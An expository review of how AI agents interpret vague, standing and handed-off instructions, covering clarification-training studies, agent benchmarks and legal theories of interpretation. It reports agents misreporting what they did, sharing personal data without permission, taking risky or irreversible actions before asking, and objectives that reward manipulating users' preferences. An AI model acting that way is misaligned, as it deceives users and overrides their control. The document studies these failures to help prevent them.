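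Listing outcomes can sway people who haven't made up their minds. If the agent offers Ana two ways to handle unpaid invoices, she may choose one only because the agent offered it. That is a reason to describe the options neutrally and not to present the agent's favourite as the normal choice.

### Training agents to ask

Language models are trained mainly to answer questions and get little practice in deciding when to ask one. In 2026, several research groups tried to change this by rewarding models for asking useful questions.

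Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to work alongside an agent that handles customer service requests. Each time the agent uses a tool, such as an order database, the small model looks at the result and decides whether to ask the customer something. During training, the researchers know the customer's true goal and calculate how probable the model finds a written description of it. The reward is:

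reward = average log-probability of the goal after the answer − average log-probability before the question

For example, if the average rises from −1.2 to −0.9, the model receives a reward of 0.3 for the question. The reward is 0 if the model doesn't ask, and it can be negative if the question is distracting. A simulated customer answers the questions and reveals details only when a question is specific and relevant. If the customer revealed details more freely, the model could be rewarded for vague questions.

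Deng and colleagues tested the trained model with five different agents on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. The model asked 1.2 questions per task but added only 0.3 steps overall, because good questions saved the agents some unnecessary work. A larger model without this training asked more than twice as many questions and slightly lowered the success rate. In a separate test, allowing more questions raised the success rate up to a point, after which it levelled off or fell.

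Misunderstandings caused only a small part of the failures, though. Deng and colleagues also tested one agent with the customer's full goal provided at the start. It succeeded on 18.0% of the tasks, compared with 15.4% with the vague request and 17.8% with the trained model's questions. The questions made up nearly all of the difference between the vague request and the full goal, but the agent still failed more than 80% of the tasks.

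Li, Wu and Meng's method, CIGAsk, uses separate rewards for when to ask and how to ask. The reward for when to ask is 0.3 if the model asks about an ambiguous request and −0.3 if it doesn't. For a clear request, the reward is −0.3 if the model asks and 0 if it doesn't. The reward for how to ask is higher the more the user's reply raises the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. If the copy weren't frozen, the reward would change as the model learned. When the researchers let the model in training score its own questions, its answers were much worse.

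They trained a model on questions about financial tables, then removed each reward in turn:

| Training | Asked when the request was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear | Score for answers after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.768 |
| No reward for when to ask | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.733 |
| No reward for how to ask | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.700 |

The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer. As intended, the reward for when to ask mostly affected how often the model asked, and removing the reward for how to ask made the questions less useful. Without the reward for when to ask, the model's questions also failed about twice as often. Sometimes it restated the request instead of asking anything, and sometimes it made up the user's reply.

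Because only about 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous, about six in ten of the model's questions would be unnecessary. In 1,000 requests, it would ask for clarification on roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 (26%) of the 840 clear ones. That could be reasonable if mistakes were serious, but neither this reward nor the one used by Deng and colleagues depends on how serious a mistake would be. Both methods could teach a model to ask good questions, but it would still need something like the value-of-information rule to decide whether a question is worth asking.

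REVOIR applies that rule without any training. In a simulated kitchen, an agent cooked meals for users who hadn't mentioned some of their preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With a few example users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an agent that always asked. The users in all these experiments were simulated, and real people give vaguer answers and lose patience.

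### How often a deployed agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a summary of the study by the software company Cosmic, the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while people interrupted it in 7.1%.

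Only some of these stops involved unclear requests. Claude Code most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35%), then to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%). It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases, to ask for missing credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval for an action in 11%. When people interrupted the agent, they most often did so to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Some of those corrections may have followed a misreading that the agent hadn't noticed.

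Anthropic takes the increase on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty. But it cautions that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that product features, such as a planning mode, may affect the figures. Claude classified the tasks and the reasons for stopping, and nearly all of the work was programming. The counts also leave out the most dangerous cases, in which the agent should have asked and didn't.

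In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If that is right, an agent could ask before every irreversible action and still interrupt people only about once in 125 actions. But Claude judged each action on its own, from limited context, so it would probably have counted moving Ana's accounts to an archive as reversible, even if the archive was going to erase them 90 days later.

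## Instructions read later or by another agent

Suppose Ana likes the agent's first clean-up and adds, "Do this on the first of every month." Her request is now a standing instruction, which the agent stores and applies later without her repeating it. The agent may also hand the job to another model that never saw her message. Either way, much of what helped the agent understand her words is gone, such as the thread she was writing in and the chance to ask her on the spot.

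### The meaning when given or the meaning now

In January, Ana told the agent to archive "the old accounts", by which she meant closed accounts. In July the company bought a competitor, and by autumn everyone, including Ana, was calling the competitor's customers "the old accounts". On 1 November the agent could keep archiving closed accounts, or it could follow the phrase's new meaning and archive the competitor's accounts.

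Judges face the same choice with old statutes. The US Supreme Court's *New Prime Inc. v. Oliveira* (2019) concerned a 1925 law that makes courts enforce arbitration agreements but exempts the "contracts of employment" of some transport workers. Dominic Oliveira drove trucks for New Prime under a contract that called him an independent contractor. Many lawyers today would take "contracts of employment" to exclude him, but dictionaries in 1925 treated "employment" more or less as a synonym for "work". The court applied the 1925 meaning, so the exemption covered Oliveira and the company couldn't force him to arbitrate.

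The court reasoned that judges who gave old words new meanings would risk amending the law without Congress and upsetting people who had relied on its settled meaning. Both risks apply to Ana's instruction. If her colleagues' habits could change its meaning, people with no authority over the agent would be rewriting her orders. The sales staff may also have planned their work around the monthly archiving. The US Supreme Court noted that a statute can refer to an outside source of law, including its later amendments, if it gives fair warning. Ana could do the same by writing "follow the company's current retention policy".

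The argument for reading an instruction by its present meaning is that a fixed reading can defeat the instruction's purpose when circumstances change. The legal scholar William Eskridge argued in 1987 that courts should interpret statutes "dynamically", in light of present conditions (recounted in He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025, *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*). British courts have a similar principle, that a statute is "always speaking". According to Tax Journal's *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v HMRC*, this means interpreting a law in light of later changes, even ones nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

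In *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v HMRC* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered whether a 1970s tax exemption for newspapers covered digital editions of The Times and The Sun. The exemption was meant to promote literacy, knowledge and informed public debate, and a tablet edition serves those aims as well as a printed one. Lord Hamblen and Lord Burrows called the publisher's argument attractive, and one of the lower tribunals had accepted it. But the publisher lost because European law required a strict reading of tax exemptions and barred countries from adding new ones.

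An agent has a similar reason to read permissions strictly. Suppose Ana lets it delete "test accounts" without asking, meaning dummy accounts that programmers created. If her colleagues later use the phrase for customers on a free trial, an agent that followed the new usage would give itself permission to delete their records. It should keep the old meaning whenever the new one would expand what it may do without asking.

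For other instructions, a sensible default is to keep the original meaning, apply it to current facts and ask when following the words no longer seems to serve the purpose. Ana can answer, unlike the Congress of 1925, so the choice between the two meanings mostly matters until she does. But the agent has to be careful about what it counts as an answer. If she looks through her standing instructions in October and clicks "Keep" next to "Clean up the old customer accounts", she may be approving it in the new sense. The agent can tell which sense she approved only if it showed her which accounts it was going to archive.

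### What to store with the words

Few systems keep enough information to do this. Ram and colleagues found that interactive systems rarely represent what a user wants as something the user can inspect, revise and reuse, and that they almost never distinguish tentative preferences from firm ones. For Ana's instruction, a useful record would be short:

| Stored item | Ana's instruction |
|---|---|
| Wording and date | "Clean up the old customer accounts", monthly, 12 January |
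| Purpose | Shorter lists for the sales staff |
| Example | A regular buyer closed her account last week: archive it |
| Counterexample | A customer hasn't logged in for three years but never closed the account: leave it alone |
| Still open | Closed accounts with unpaid invoices: leave them until Ana decides |

Recording only the purpose wouldn't be enough, because deleting the accounts would also shorten the lists. The example shows what the agent should do to an account, and the counterexample rules out Ben's understanding of "old". If anyone questions the words later, the date shows which usage to look up. The record doesn't need a real customer's name, so it adds little to the personal data the company holds.

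The agent also needs to know when to check the instruction again. It should do so when:

- colleagues start using a word in the instruction differently;
- the number of matching accounts is far outside its usual range;
- a tool starts to work differently, for example if the archive begins erasing records after 90 days;
- the company replaces the model that the agent runs on;
- Ana corrects a result, or a new plan conflicts with the stored purpose;
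- somebody else takes over Ana's job;
- a year has passed since she last confirmed the details.

Some of these events don't require asking Ana anything. Suppose the company replaces the model in May. The agent can test the new model on the stored example and counterexample, using a copy of the database. If the new model proposes to delete the regular buyer's account, the developer has to fix the model, because Ana's meaning hasn't changed.

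In July, after the takeover, the agent notices that people now call the 8,000 acquired accounts "the old accounts". It archives the month's 30 closed accounts as usual and asks, "I've archived only the accounts that customers closed. Do you also want me to archive the 8,000 from the company we bought?" In October the sales team announces that it will write to former customers. Archiving those customers' accounts may now hinder the staff it was supposed to help, so the agent asks Ana before the next run.

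Some changes produce no event that the agent can see, such as Ana gradually coming to think that an account isn't old until three months after its owner closes it. The yearly check is meant to catch these changes, and it should use borderline cases from recent jobs. Asking "Last month I archived an account two days after the customer closed it. Is that still right?" is more likely to reveal the change than asking "Is this instruction still correct?" The list could also produce too many questions for someone with fifty standing instructions, so the agent should combine related questions and ask only when a wrong guess would matter.

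### Old memories and new instructions

*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tests how agents use stored preferences and respond to new ones. Each agent had to book or buy something, such as a flight, from a simulated website with six options. The agent started with the user's request, standing instructions and a dated list of past preferences. Liu created 192 situations and ran each in ten versions, changing one thing at a time. The main results cover 17 open-weight models on 151 of the situations.

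An agent succeeded only if it placed the right order, shared no unnecessary personal details, got the required permissions and reported truthfully what it had done. Success rates ranged from 2% to 82%, while a simple program that followed fixed rules succeeded every time.

Outdated memories caused little trouble. In one version, the list contained an older entry that contradicted the current preference, such as a note that the user didn't need a nonstop flight. Agents violated the current preference in 21% of runs, compared with 19% without the older entry, a difference that could be due to chance. However, both entries had dates and concerned the same choice, so the agent only had to follow the newer one. If Ana's department changed what it means by "old", there would be no dated entry recording the change.

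Agents did worse when an entry in memory required them to check with the user. In one entry, the user wasn't sure about a feature and wanted the agent to ask before booking. Agents asked in 46% of those runs, and the model that performed best overall asked in 42%. Under the standing instructions, agents also had to ask before sharing two personal details, but in 22% of ordinary runs they shared such a detail without asking. Storing "leave them until Ana decides" therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will wait. A developer could have a separate program block any action on an account marked as open in the record.

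When the user added a requirement after the agent's first action, the success rate was 10 points higher than when nothing changed, but this overstates how well agents handled the new instruction. Liu attributes the increase to the options. Three of the six met the original requirement, so an agent could still choose one that was more expensive than necessary. Only one met both requirements, which made the right choice easier to find. When the user just repeated the original requirement, the success rate rose by only 2 points. The new requirement also led to more unnecessary questions, and more agents ran out of steps.

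Results from a separate set of tasks support storing what the principal doesn't want. Agents had to cancel a subscription while the website offered discounts or a pause. When the user had included a sentence ruling out such offers in advance, no agent accepted one in 1,343 attempts. Without that sentence, agents accepted an offer or a pause in 168 of 1,343 attempts, nearly all by three models. But the user had ruled out exactly what the website would offer, and Ana can't foresee every situation in which an agent might misapply her words.

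### Agents that wait for something to happen

Some requests stay open for weeks because the agent can't fulfil them yet. *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChronosBench, a test for such requests. In an example from the same project, a woman wants a compact washing machine for at most 2,500 yuan, with a good energy rating and a two-year warranty. Nothing suitable is for sale, so the agent sets a reminder, watches the listings and will contact her when one fits. In the harder cases, the user's needs change during the wait. This woman raises her budget to 3,000 yuan and also wants a quick-wash setting, so the agent has to replace the reminder and keep waiting.

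In half of the cases nothing suitable ever appears, and the agent should stay silent. The share of cases that agents handled correctly was:

| Model | Needs stay the same | Needs change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.5% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.1% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.1% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on similar dialogues | 94.4% | 85.2% |

GPT-4.1 often reported the task as finished or gave no response when it should have set a new reminder. Gemini 3 Pro failed mostly because it didn't reply in the required format. The harder cases also had more steps, and a single wrong step could end the conversation, so the change in needs may not explain the whole drop. There were only 54 of these cases, and the trained model succeeded on seven more than Claude Sonnet 4.

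All of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better. In the test, the simulated user announces the change as soon as the agent gets in touch. The test therefore measures whether an agent updates a task after hearing that the user's needs have changed, but not whether it would notice a change that nobody mentioned. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that real intentions may drift over a much longer time.

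### When the agent changes what the person wants

An agent that follows a person's wishes over time can also influence those wishes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to choose between her earlier preference and her current one.

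Suppose developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It might learn that soothing her worries about health makes her more satisfied than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up content with fast food, although this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the original instruction.

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases mathematically. At each time t, the world is in some state sₜ and the agent takes an action aₜ. The symbol θₜ stands for everything about the person's state of mind that affects how she would judge the result, and the agent's actions can change it. Two ways to score the agent are:

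initial preferences: Σ R(θ₀; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

current preferences: Σ R(θₜ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

R is the person's rating of what happened at each step. The first formula always uses the preferences she had at the start, while the second uses her preferences at that step. The first roughly corresponds to following an instruction as Ana meant it in January, and the second to following it as she would mean it now.

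Scoring an agent at each step by the user's preferences at that time gives it a reason to change those preferences. In one example, an agent can show a man conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates every later one +100. Over three or more steps, the agent gets its highest score by converting him.

Scoring by initial preferences can prevent legitimate changes of mind. If the man already believes in conspiracies when the scoring starts, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him believing, even if he later loses interest. This method also doesn't stop the agent from changing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An agent that served his initial ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one even though he was unhappy.

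Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found a flaw in each. Some reward harmful influence, and others are so cautious that the agent often can't do anything. One of the cautious ones allows a course of action only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. In the conspiracy example, only doing nothing passes this test. For Ana's accounts, the same test favours archiving over permanent deletion, because Ana could still restore the records if she later wanted them back.

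These invented examples show what an objective would reward. They aren't evidence that deployed agents manipulate people, but the incentive could arise in ordinary office work. Suppose a company trains its agent on how pleased managers are with each monthly report. The agent could score well by archiving more of the accounts Ana cares about, or by writing reports that gradually persuade her to care about the total. Comparing each job with the example and counterexample she gave in January would expose the second strategy, provided she can still change them herself when she has a good reason.

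Asking her doesn't avoid the problem entirely. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that people form many preferences through interaction, so asking about a preference can help create it. In experiments, people judged the same medical treatment more favourably when they read about survival rates instead of death rates. Choosing an option can also make people like it more, especially if they had no strong preference beforehand, as with Ana and the unpaid invoices. The agent should therefore record whether she raised a point herself or picked one of its suggestions, and be more willing to revisit her answer if it supplied the options. Ram and colleagues found that systems rarely track this.

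### Passing the instruction to another model

Many companies divide work between agents. Suppose one agent talks to Ana and plans the job, and another operates the database. If the planning agent writes "Clean up the old accounts", the database agent has to interpret the phrase without having talked to her.

He et al. measured how often models interpret the same written rule differently. They took 56 rules from an early version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, such as "minimize overall threats to humanity", and had five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

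For 20 of the 56 rules, the five judges were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about equal treatment and the other about wanting only what benefits humanity, they were not unanimous in more than 85%. This measure makes disagreement look large because it counts a conversation even if only one judge dissents. He et al. therefore also calculated the entropy of the verdicts, which is 0.72 bits when the judges split four to one and 0.97 bits when they split three to two.

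They then told all the judges how to interpret the rules, using 12 strategies adapted from those courts use. One strategy was to read a rule narrowly, by its text, and another was to read it broadly, by its purpose. Without such an instruction, the models mostly leaned towards broad readings, though this varied with the rule. An anecdote in the paper shows how far a broad reading can go. GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. After hearing that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, it locked a couple in the lift to keep them safe.

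He and colleagues tested the strategies on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. For each rule, average disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no instruction about how to interpret the rule. But no strategy worked for every rule. Many helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, while only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. A developer would have to test which strategy suits each instruction.

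Rewriting the rules reduced disagreement further. One model judged each conversation under all 12 strategies, and another revised the rule until the verdicts converged. One rule originally required a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revised rule only required it not to "promote or condone" them, and the average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

That revision substantially changed the rule's meaning, although most of the seven people who checked it didn't think so. A reply about bicycle repair doesn't oppose torture, so it could fail the original rule, but it clearly satisfies the new one. The revision may well be an improvement, since such a reply has no need to mention torture. However, it removed the disagreement partly by changing what the rule required. He et al. acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee that models follow the rule-maker's intent.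 Agents would also agree almost perfectly on how to apply "Permanently delete every account with no login for twelve months", but doing so would destroy the records of Ana's customers.

Courts can often consult records of why a legislature passed a law, but He and colleagues point out that developers who write rules for AI systems leave no comparable record. The record stored with Ana's instruction can serve this purpose in a hand-off. The planning agent should send it along with her exact words and label its own interpretation as an interpretation. If the planning agent writes "Ana wrote 'clean up'; I take this to mean 'archive'", the database agent can check that reading against the example. It can't do so if the planning agent sends only "Archive the accounts" or "Delete the accounts".

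### Certifying a shared vocabulary

Agents that often work together could instead test in advance which words they use in the same way. Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, propose a procedure for doing this with two agents:

1. Choose a set of cases that both agents can see, such as customer records or social media posts.
2. For each word, ask both agents whether it applies to each case. They can answer yes, no or neutral, and a public log records every answer.
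3. Count the cases where both gave a definite answer, and how many of those answers contradict each other.
4. Calculate an upper limit for the true rate of contradiction. Certify the word if the limit is below a chosen threshold and both agents gave definite answers often enough.
5. Use only certified words in messages where a misunderstanding would matter.
6. Repeat the test on new cases at regular intervals, and withdraw any word that no longer passes.

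The fourth step needs an upper limit because a small sample can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two agents contradict each other about "inactive" in 4 of 200 cases, which is 2%. The Wilson method gives the upper limit as:

[p + z²/2k + z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)] ÷ (1 + z²/k)

Here p is the observed rate, 0.02, and k is the number of cases, 200. For a 95% interval, z is 1.96, so the upper limit is (0.0200 + 0.0096 + 0.0217) ÷ 1.0192, or about 5.0%. The true rate could plausibly be more than twice the observed one.

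Schoenegger and colleagues use a one-sided limit, which allows a 5% chance of error only at the upper end. That makes z about 1.645 and the limit 4.4%. With a threshold of 5%, "inactive" passes under their method but narrowly fails under the standard interval, whose limit is 5.03%. Even two agents who never contradict each other need at least 52 cases to pass their test.

The guarantee applies to each word separately. If a message depends on three certified words, each with a 5% contradiction rate, and the disagreements are independent, the agents could disagree about at least one of the words 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). Schoenegger and colleagues also note that two agents might agree about "high" and about "risk" but not about "high-risk". For Ana's instruction, certifying "old customer account" as a whole would be safer.

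In simulations with six colour words, using only certified words cut contradictions from 7.4% to 2.1% when the agents differed on some words. When their meanings were completely unrelated, the procedure usually certified nothing, which is correct but leaves the agents with no words to use. In another simulation, one agent's meaning for a word changed after certification. Contradictions rose from 2.2% to 4.6% while the list of certified words stayed fixed, then fell to about 2% once retesting removed the affected word.

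Schoenegger and colleagues also trained two copies of a small language model to apply different policies for moderating online content. Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed, while "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" failed. Contradictions fell from 5.3% to 2.6%, but the final test had only 50 cases, so the second figure reflects about two contradictions at most. Without the words that failed, the two copies also can't tell each other that a post is harmful or spam, which is much of a moderator's job.

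They suggest that agents could recover a lost word by adopting a common meaning. The agent that has given more definite answers about the word becomes the reference, the other agent copies its usage, and both retake the test. This would be the wrong way to interpret an instruction from Ana. If the database agent had classified thousands of accounts by login date, the planning agent would copy its meaning of "old", even though the planning agent was the one that had talked to her.

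Two agents can also agree and both be wrong about what Ana meant. If both wrongly take "clean up" to mean "delete", they would agree in all 200 cases, and the upper limit on their contradiction rate would be only 1.3%, so the word would pass easily. Shared mistakes like this are especially likely when both agents run on the same model, since a model often repeats its mistakes.

The remedy is to make the principal one of the parties. Ana could judge a set of accounts, and the company could certify a word only if each agent's answers matched hers. That would take at least 52 judgements per word, which is too many for a whole vocabulary but reasonable for a few expressions that can trigger a permanent deletion. She would also have to repeat some of the judgements occasionally, because her meaning can change too.

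## Testing whether an agent acts on the intended meaning

Most tests of whether agents understand requests start from a task that an agent can already do. Researchers remove part of the instruction or make it vaguer, run the agent again and compare the results. They usually repeat this run with a simulated user, a language model that is given the missing information and answers the agent's questions. For Ana, the complete instruction might be "Move every closed customer account from the live system to the archive", and the vague one "Clean up the old customer accounts". If the agent succeeds with the complete instruction and fails with the vague one, the missing information probably explains the failure. The run with the simulated user shows whether the agent can get that information by asking.

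### Removing part of the instruction

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, February 2026) used this method on office work, programming and tasks that combine several online tools. A language model picked out details that an agent would need and couldn't easily guess, such as a file name or a threshold, and deleted one or two of them. This produced 285 incomplete instructions.

Pu and colleagues classified the instructions by what agents did with them, not by how ambiguous the wording looked. They ran agents several times on each instruction and recorded which of the task's checks each run passed. Every run failed for 121 instructions, some runs succeeded but the results varied for 94, and the agents reliably filled in what was missing for the other 70. They discarded instructions that had turned into complete requests for something else, as when a request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a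 request for all users.

A list of passed checks only roughly describes an end state. If the only check is whether the closed accounts are in the archive, an agent that deleted them and an agent that left them alone both fail, so the two runs count as ending the same way.

On the tool tasks, the five models succeeded at least once in three attempts on this share of tasks:

| Model | Complete | One detail missing | With questions | Two details missing | With questions |
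|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% | 76.3% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% | 63.2% | 38.7% | 66.1% |

These drops are probably larger than ordinary users would see. Pu and colleagues chose tasks that three of the models could complete, which is why those models score 100%. They also made sure that half of the incomplete instructions were ones on which agents had always failed. On that half, getting answers to its questions raised Opus 4.5's success rate from 14% to 70%.

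The models differed in how much they asked. On the tool tasks, GPT-5.2 asked something in 97% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. Overall, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 percentage points from asking, but Sonnet 4.5 asked about half as many questions. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.2's questions raised its score from 69% to 91%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On the office tasks, questions added only 4 to 7 points for any model. With a note that the user was very busy, Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer than half as many questions as it did with a note that the user was waiting to answer them, and it gained less from asking.

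A test that passes an agent for succeeding at least once in three attempts is lenient when the agent can delete things. An agent that destroyed Ana's records in half of its runs would pass 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), but it would get all three attempts right only 12.5% of the time.

### Is vague wording worse than missing wording?

Pu and colleagues also compared deleting a detail to replacing it with a vague phrase. In one task, the user wants the header cells of a spreadsheet in a particular sky blue, and the agent received either no colour or "a specific shade of blue". Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of the office tasks when the detail was deleted and on 19.2% when a vague phrase replaced it. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague phrases lead agents to guess confidently, while an obvious gap may prompt them to ask.

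This comparison covers only one model. All 285 instructions in the main test have details deleted rather than made vague, whereas Ana's request has no obvious gap. If vague wording is harder to handle than missing details, the main scores understate the difficulty of requests like hers.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite in October, after testing newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 tasks. The models succeeded on 76.5% of the complete tasks, 25.0% of those with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% of those with no stated goal. But nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask about a missing goal counted as unsuccessful. Huang and colleagues estimated that if each agent that asked had received the complete instruction, the order would have reversed, with success rates of 36.6% for missing goals and 31.6% for ambiguous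 ones. This fits the idea that agents notice an obvious gap more easily than a vague word.

When the instruction instead left out what the agent wasn't allowed to do, agents still finished 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with complete instructions, but they broke at least one of the missing rules every time. An agent can't be blamed for breaking a rule it had no way of knowing, but a test that checked only whether the work was finished would have missed these violations.

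### Well-cited answers to a different question

Agents that write research reports can misread a request too, and their mistakes are harder to see. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), three junior researchers spent two weeks asking DR Tulu questions from their own work. DR Tulu is an agent that searches the literature and writes a report with citations. If an answer didn't satisfy them, the researchers reworded the question. Wen and colleagues collected 203 pairs of first and final questions, and in 176 of them the final question contained information that the first lacked.

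Of those 176 first questions, 45% lacked a limit on the scope, such as a period or a population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. Some lacked more than one. These omissions are more convincing than details deleted by a program because people made them naturally, but they come from only three people. The researchers had read at least one answer before they wrote the final question, so they may have learned or decided some of the added details after asking the first one, as Ana would if someone asked her about unpaid invoices.

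Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing test sets, a method they call UNDERSPEC-DR. They gave the incomplete questions to DR Tulu, another research agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with search tools. They scored each answer by how fully it covered what the complete question required. On the largest set, removing all three kinds of information lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.29 for DR Tulu, from 0.84 to 0.33 for Tongyi and from 0.61 to 0.22 for GPT-5.4.

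The citations stayed about as accurate as before. The share of cited documents that supported the claims they were cited for went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant.

One question shows how both results can be true. It asked about the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils removed. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its coverage score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader could check every reference in such an answer and find nothing wrong, because a citation check compares each claim with its source, not with what the reader wanted to know. Likewise, an agent that deleted 900 of Ana's customers could give her an accurate list of their last login dates.

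The agents mostly gave no sign of noticing the gaps. On the largest set, with everything removed, 74% to 93% of responses neither asked a question nor stated an assumption. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 18% of cases, and the other two agents did so in about 1% or less. Some of the agents might have recognised the gaps if asked about them, as Su and Cardie's models often did with ambiguity.

Stating an assumption didn't reliably help either. In three of the four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more coverage than answers with no sign that the agent had noticed a problem. This is weak evidence against stating assumptions, because agents may notice only the largest gaps. Some of the lost coverage was also unavoidable, because a general answer is a fair response to a general question about tranexamic acid.

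### Noticing, asking and holding back

A single success rate doesn't show where an agent went wrong, so *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested three abilities separately on incomplete descriptions of software problems: noticing that something is missing, asking a useful question, and using the answer. Letting models ask improved their performance by 74% in the best case, though the models are old. Testing the abilities separately is still useful because an agent that asks Ana the right question and then ignores her answer needs a different fix from one that never asks.

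An agent can do well on incomplete requests by always being cautious. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by testing agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair and refuse or ask in the other, which differs by a single change. For Ana, the change might be that the archive now erases records after 90 days. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

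The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they shouldn't. They were no more likely to hold back when a task would change something than when it only asked for information. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, they went ahead and then told the user that they hadn't. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. A test that checked only the agent's final message would have counted some of these runs as successes.

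*DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, on requests with an unclear goal, a false assumption, a missing value or ambiguous wording. It used simulated users with five temperaments, from logical to evasive. On operating system and database tasks, the models' scores fell by an average of 41% to 50%, depending on the fault. In tasks that involved a risky tool, the models used it before asking anything about 70% of the time when a value was missing or an assumption was false.

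Letting agents ask questions raised success on those tasks by up to about 20 points on average. But it lowered success on tasks that used online services, by 25 points when the wording was ambiguous. Bao and colleagues found that some models stopped writing commands in the required format once they could ask questions, and others mistook technical errors for unclear requests and gave up. Agents also succeeded less often with evasive users (57%) than with impulsive ones (about 70%), so a test with one helpful simulated user may overestimate how well an agent performs.

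### Newer models

Stronger models still have these difficulties. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) gave 74 web tasks to nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each task came once in its original wording and four times in the words of simulated people, such as an expert or a retired person. In the simulated people's words, the average share of requirements met fell from 0.689 to 0.441, and every model lost between 28% and 45% of its score.

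In 59.9% of the cases where a model did worse, it had acted on something the user mentioned and still got it wrong. Only 17.1% of the losses came entirely from things the user had never mentioned, so missing information wasn't the main reason. Another 11.2% weren't really failures, because the user had asked to see a draft first and the scoring program checked for the finished action.

Asking more questions didn't help. When Li and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting, its score on the reworded requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421. In the main experiment, only 24% of the models' 609 questions were about something the user had left out.

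*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents know which details to look up and which to ask about. If a user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in past bookings, but it has to ask about the time and the number of guests. The best of seven models, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required actions but got everything right for the user in only 47.7% of the tasks. It asked about 44% of the details that only the user could supply, and about a third of its questions were unnecessary.

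### What the tests leave out

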